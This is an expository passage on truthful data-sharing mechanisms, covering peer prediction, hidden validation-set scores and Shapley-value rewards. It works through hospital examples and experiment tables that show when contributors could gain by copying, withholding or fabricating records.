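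Hiding the test set is not enough to reward truthful data if the mediator only counts correct predictions. The model predicts recovery whether the hospital reports its data honestly, triples its records or omits the patient who did not recover, so all three submissions have the same accuracy.

### Using the other contributors as the test

A mediator without any test data can score each contributor by how well its data predicts everyone else's. This approach, peer prediction, comes from research on how to get honest reports when nobody can check the answers. Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply it to data sets. Contributor $i$'s score is

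$$s_i=\log\frac{p(D_{-i}\mid D_i)}{p(D_{-i})},$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the others' data. The score is positive if the others' records look more likely after the mediator has seen contributor $i$'s. Altering a data set cannot add information about records that its owner has never seen, so a contributor who believes that the others are honest expects the highest score from being honest too.

With two contributors, however, the scores are always equal, since

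$$\log\frac{p(D_2\mid D_1)}{p(D_2)}=\log\frac{p(D_1,D_2)}{p(D_1)\,p(D_2)}=\log\frac{p(D_1\mid D_2)}{p(D_1)}.$$

In a synthetic example from Sim, Fan and colleagues, one contributor has 400 records and the other has 300. Peer prediction pays them the same, but their Shapley values under the hidden-set score described below are 0.098 and 0.066. Chen, Shen and Zheng say that more accurate data does not necessarily earn more under their mechanism.

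To stay within a budget $B$ and never charge anyone, they convert the scores into payments of

$$\frac{B}{n}\cdot\frac{s_i-L}{R-L},$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the lowest and highest possible scores, which the mediator works out in advance. With a budget of 100, two contributors and scores between −2 and 3, a score of 0.5 earns 25. But a score of zero, which means that the data is no help in predicting the other contributor's, still earns 20. Chen, Shen and Zheng acknowledge that someone with no data could therefore submit fake records and make money, and could make more by opening several accounts.

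Contributors could also invent data together, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium but not the one that pays the most. Two hospitals that each have three recoveries among four patients score 0.46 if they report truthfully. If each instead claims a thousand recoveries and no other outcomes, they score 6.2, because the invented datasets predict each other so well.

### A validation set that nobody has seen

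Zheng, Qi and colleagues keep the formula and replace the others' data with a validation set $T^*$ that only the mediator can see:

$$v(D)=\log p(T^*\mid D)-\log p(T^*).$$

The mediator announces this rule before contributors submit anything. In the hospital example, suppose the validation set is a single hidden patient. The model gives this patient a 50% chance of recovery before it has any data. If the hospital submits all four records, its score is $\log(0.667/0.5)=0.288$ if the patient recovers and $\log(0.333/0.5)=-0.405$ otherwise. The hospital believes the chance of recovery is 67%, so it expects a score of 0.057 on average. The last column of the table shows its expected score with a very large number of hidden patients.

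| Submission | Predicted chance | Score if patient recovers | Score if not | Expected, one patient | Expected, very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four records | 66.7% | 0.288 | −0.405 | 0.057 | 0.36 |
| Three copies of each | 71.4% | 0.357 | −0.560 | 0.051 | 0.06 |
| One recovery left out | 60% | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.047 | 0.30 |
| Non-recovery left out | 80% | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

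Copying makes the model more confident than four patients justify, and the logarithmic score falls sharply when a confident prediction is wrong. But with one hidden patient, tripling the data lowers the hospital's expected score by only about 10%. The mediator needs a reasonably large validation set to make copying lower the score substantially.

Calculating $p(T^*\mid D)$ directly can be hard, because it means averaging over every possible value of the model's parameters. Zheng, Qi and colleagues show that the mediator can pick any single parameter value $\eta$ and use

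$$v(D)=\log\frac{p(\eta\mid D)\,p(\eta\mid T^*)}{p(\eta)\,p(\eta\mid D,T^*)}.$$

If a hidden patient recovers and $\eta=50\%$, the ratio is $1.25\times1/(1\times0.9375)=4/3$, the same as $0.667/0.5$. In a logistic regression test with five sampling chains, this calculation took 3,130 steps to converge, while the average over all parameters had not converged after 20,000.

In the simulations where copying raised test accuracy, copying lowered this score slightly, from 2.45 to 2.42. Deleting records lowered the score from 2.14 to 1.78.

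The guarantee applies before the hospital learns its score. If the hidden patient does not recover, the honest hospital gets −0.405 and may wish it had left out a recovery. Zheng, Qi and colleagues prove that only a score that gives every data set the same value can rule out such regret. They also prove that no useful score can guarantee honesty if the contributor knows something relevant that is not in its data.

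Each contributor's score depends only on its own records and the validation set, so other contributors' data cannot lower it. For the same reason, the score does not account for redundancy. In the synthetic example near the start, it ranked 250 duplicated records slightly above 300 original ones.

### From one data set to the Shapley value

Sim, Fan and colleagues apply the hidden-set score to every coalition's pooled data, then calculate Shapley values or other semivalues. Each contributor's reward then depends on what others contribute, so redundant data earns less. It is not obvious that contributors still do best by submitting truthful data, because a contributor's Shapley value includes terms that depend on its partners' data.

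The proof begins with a contributor on its own. If its true data set is $\bar D_i$ and it submits $D_i$ instead, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(\bar D_i)-v(D_i)\bigr]=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(T\mid\bar D_i)\,\|\,p(T\mid D_i)\bigr)\ge0.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predictions is from another. It is zero only when the predictions are identical.

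The same argument shows that a contributor with partners expects to lose by lying, whatever data the partners hold. Averaging over the data they might hold gives an expected loss $L_C\ge0$ for each coalition $C$ that the contributor could join.

In each marginal contribution $v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)$, the contributor's data affects only the first term, and a semivalue's weights are never negative. The expected loss from lying is therefore

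$$\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_{|C|}\,L_C\ge0.$$

Submitting truthful data is strictly better than submitting anything that would change the model's conclusions, provided all the weights are positive, which they are for the Shapley value.

As with information gain, the contributors have to agree on a Bayesian model and a prior. They must also believe that the validation set comes from the population that the model describes. Their data need not be of the same kind. For example, a hospital with less precise instruments can tell the mediator, and the model will account for the lower precision.

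The step with partners also assumes that each contributor believes the others are honest. A hospital that suspects its partner of mislabelling patients might submit extra copies of its own records to outweigh the errors, and the proof would no longer apply to it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, as in peer prediction, but contributors have less reason to coordinate on lies here. Shapley values add up to the value of the full data set, which is highest in expectation when everyone is honest, so no joint lie can raise the group's expected total.

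If a mediator wants honesty to be each contributor's best strategy whatever the others do, it can pay contributors only for the value their data has on its own. This brings back the redundancy problem. One compromise is to give small coalitions more weight, so that scores depend less on other people's data.

### What a liar can do to its rivals

A contributor might accept a lower score if its rivals' scores fell further. Sim, Fan and colleagues prove that it cannot expect this to happen. If contributor $i$ lies, its own expected loss exceeds rival $k$'s by

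$$\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i,k\}}\bigl(w_{|C|}+w_{|C|+1}\bigr)L_C\ge0.$$

Suppose there are two contributors, and a lie by one lowers the liar's standalone value by $a$ and the joint value by $b$, on average. The liar's Shapley value then falls by an average of $(a+b)/2$ and the rival's by $(b-a)/2$. The liar therefore loses $a$ more than the rival, and $a$ cannot be negative. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the rival's Shapley value rises.

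A contributor who expects to rank below a rival can sometimes raise its chance of overtaking that rival by lying. Sim, Fan and colleagues conclude that lying cannot improve such a contributor's position, which is true of the expected gap between the scores but not of this chance. Suppose that the mediator will buy only from the top scorer, and that a rival's data gives the single hidden patient a 70% chance of recovery. With two contributors, the Shapley values rank them in the same order as their standalone scores. The honest hospital predicts 67%, so it ranks first only if the patient does not recover, which it thinks has a one-in-three chance. If it leaves out its non-recovery and predicts 80%, it ranks first whenever the patient recovers, a two-in-three chance. The lie doubles its chance of a sale, although it lowers its expected score from 0.057 to 0.008. A larger validation set would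 make this gamble less attractive.

### Paying from a limited budget

Hidden-set scores have no upper limit, so a mediator with limited money has to scale them. It can safely divide every score by a number fixed in advance, because this reduces the rewards for honesty and lying by the same factor. This is equivalent to the preset price per unit of score described earlier. The mediator could base the number on earlier collaborations.

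Dividing by the highest score keeps every reward within the budget, but a contributor's submission can then affect the divisor. Sim, Fan and colleagues can prove only that honesty maximises the ratio of the contributor's expected score to the expected top score. (They add a constant to the divisor if necessary to keep it positive.) A lie could still increase the contributor's expected reward. Suppose that honesty gives a contributor a score of 6 when the top score is 12, so it receives 50% of the maximum reward. Suppose that a lie would instead give it, with equal chances, a score of 4 when the top score is 4 or a score of 7 when the top score is 20. Its average score falls to 5.5 and the average top score is still 12, so the ratio of averages drops to 46%. But its reward is 100% of the maximum in the first case and 35% in the second, which averages 67.5%. These numbers are invented, and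 a real lie might not produce them, but the proof does not rule them out.

The protection against hurting rivals can fail when a fixed pool is shared in proportion to the scores, because each share depends on the sum of all the scores. Suppose two contributors' data are worth 3 and 1 separately and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. The first contributor falsifies some entries that matter only in combination with the second's records. Its standalone value stays at 3, but the joint value drops to 6. Both Shapley values fall by 1, to 4 and 2, which is consistent with the theorem, yet the liar's share of the pool rises from 62.5% to 66.7%. This lie works because the data are complementary. When the data mostly overlap, lying probably reduces the liar's standalone value more than the joint value, which lowers its share.

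The mediator can also cap each reward. According to Sim, Fan and colleagues, honesty is then still a best choice but not always the only one, because a contributor whose reward would exceed the cap can change its data without lowering the reward it receives. In their synthetic test with a cap of 0.06, contributor 0 received the maximum reward whether it submitted its honest data or three copies of it.

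That description fits a contributor who is sure to be above the cap. If a contributor could end up above or below it, the cap can make honesty the worse choice. The next table applies a cap of 0.2 to the hospital with one hidden patient, assuming that no other contributor has any data. The last column shows the results if the mediator instead treats negative scores as zero so that nobody owes money.

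| Submission | Expected score | With a cap of 0.2 | With a floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four records | 0.057 | −0.002 | 0.192 |
| Three copies of each | 0.051 | −0.053 | 0.238 |
| One recovery left out | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.122 |
| Non-recovery left out | 0.008 | −0.172 | 0.313 |

A cap reduces the reward for a confident correct prediction but not the penalty for a mistake, so the hospital does better by withholding a record to make the model more cautious. A floor has the opposite effect and encourages exaggeration. It also attracts people with no data, who can submit random records and get paid whenever they score above zero by chance. Sim, Fan and colleagues make the same point about any scheme that protects contributors from loss. Truthfulness therefore conflicts with individual rationality as well as with a budget.

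Strict truthfulness is also incompatible with guaranteeing that someone always receives the maximum reward. For example, under the model-reward rule with the exponent $\rho$, the top contributor gets the full model however small its lead. It can therefore withhold data until it is only just ahead. If it cares only about the model's quality, its only loss is that the full model is slightly worse. If the reward is a fixed sum of money, it loses nothing.

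### How the scores respond to false data

Sim, Fan and colleagues tested the mechanism by having one contributor, numbered 0, submit either its true data or one of five altered versions while the others submitted their true data. With three contributors, the true data earned the highest average Shapley value on synthetic, heart-disease and power-plant data. The table shows contributor 0's average Shapley value in two larger tests. The blood-cell task was to sort images of cells into eight types.

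| Contributor 0 submits | 20 contributors, synthetic data | 6 contributors, blood-cell images |
|---|---|---|
| True data | 0.01608 | 1.1600 |
| Half of its records | 0.01099 | 1.1163 |
| Noisy or wrong outcomes | 0.01137 | 1.1215 |
| Three copies of each record | 0.01605 | 1.1666 |
| True data plus mislabelled synthetic records | −0.00578 | 1.1401 |
| Noisy inputs | 0.00620 | 1.1534 |

In the 20-contributor test, withholding half the data lowered contributor 0's score by almost a third, and adding mislabelled records made the score negative. Copying lowered it by 0.2%, which is much smaller than the variation between runs (the standard deviations were 0.003 for true data and 0.006 for copies). The evidence that copying lowers the score is therefore much weaker than the evidence that withholding data or adding mislabelled records does.

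With the blood-cell images, contributor 0 scored 0.6% higher when it submitted three copies of its data than when it was honest, although according to the caption honesty gives it its highest value. If the mediator divided a fixed pool in proportion to these scores, copying would raise contributor 0's share from 16.63% to 16.73%. Copying also lowered the scores of four of the five other contributors, which contradicts the caption's claim that their values are lowest when contributor 0 is honest.

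Sim, Fan and colleagues acknowledge the exception elsewhere and attribute it to the prior, which was so vague that the model remained too uncertain even after seeing the real data. The copies reduced some of this excess uncertainty. This result does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that contributors accept the prior. But contributors who think the agreed prior is too vague have a reason to copy, and a mediator may create that reason by choosing a vague prior to be neutral.

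Errors in the validation set have the opposite effect, because they can favor more cautious predictions. Suppose the mediator records the wrong outcome for 20% of its hidden patients and the model does not allow for this. The hospital that expects 67% of patients to recover should then expect the mediator to record 60% as recovered. If the hospital leaves out one recovery, the model predicts exactly 60%, and the expected score rises from 0.010 to 0.020. In the experiments, truthful data still scored highest when the validation outcomes had only a little noise. With more noise, withholding half the data scored higher on the synthetic task, and submitting noisy outcomes scored higher on the other tasks.

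A dishonest partner can also make it worthwhile for a contributor to copy its own data. When another contributor set 10% of its outcomes to a wrong value in the synthetic test, or relabelled 6% of its blood cells, contributor 0 could raise its score by adding copies of its own data, which outweighed the errors. In most tests with a dishonest partner, however, honesty was still the best choice.

### Validation data from the contributors themselves

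In some applications, privacy rules make it hard for the mediator to get a validation set. Sim, Fan and colleagues suggest setting aside part of each contributor's submission and calculating everyone's Shapley values once for each part. Contributor $i$'s reward is the sum of its values on the parts taken from the others:

$$r_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\phi_i^{(T_j)},$$

where $T_j$ is the part taken from contributor $j$.

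Leaving out $T_i$ is essential because a contributor evaluated on its own records can add strange synthetic ones that only its own data predicts, which raised its reward in the synthetic test. Excluding it also means that two equally useful contributors may get different rewards, since each is evaluated on a slightly different set of tests. Unlike peer prediction, though, the rule can give two contributors different rewards, and it accounts for redundancy among the others.

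Contributors who reported honestly earned the highest average reward on all the data sets in the main tests when a quarter of each data set was held back for validation. When half was held back, copying data earned more on the synthetic data, because the mediator was training on only half of the contributor's data and the copies made up for some of the missing half. Sim, Fan and colleagues therefore recommend small validation sets, though these also give noisier scores.

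False records now also distort the mediator's tests of the other contributors, because the mediator uses some of those records as test data. When contributor 0 added mislabelled records, the other two contributors' rewards fell, whereas with a fixed validation set they usually rose when contributor 0 submitted worse data. A contributor who wants its rivals to earn less therefore has more power when the mediator has no validation set.

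### Where the guarantee stops

The proofs cover Bayesian models, which produce a probability for every possible outcome. These include some neural networks. Sim, Fan and colleagues leave out federated learning, and they leave for future work ordinary training, which searches for a single best set of parameters. The calculations can be slow. For a small neural network on the power-plant data, valuing the coalitions of three contributors took about an hour for each kind of submission.

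A contributor is honest if it submits the data set that best captures its knowledge, even if that differs from the records as collected. It may, for example, remove outliers or add mirror images of its photographs. Under this definition, it is unclear whether submitting synthetic records from a generative model is dishonest. Sim, Fan and colleagues suggest that the mediator make useful additions of this kind for everyone, so that contributors have no reason to make their own. Noise added to protect patients' privacy counts as honest only if the contributor declares it and the agreed model includes it.

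The guarantee also covers only the reward. A firm that profits when competitors get a worse model may accept a lower score, which is why schemes for competing firms add penalties. When lying lowers a contributor's score as little as copying did in the 20-contributor test, even a small outside benefit would justify it.

Finally, besides trusting the mediator with their records, contributors must trust it to choose the validation set fairly and keep it secret. The mediator could help a favoured hospital by choosing validation patients who resemble that hospital's own, or by showing that hospital the validation set. Even an honest mediator can gradually reveal the set if it uses the same patients every year and publishes the scores, because a contributor can change its data slightly each time and see which changes raise its score.
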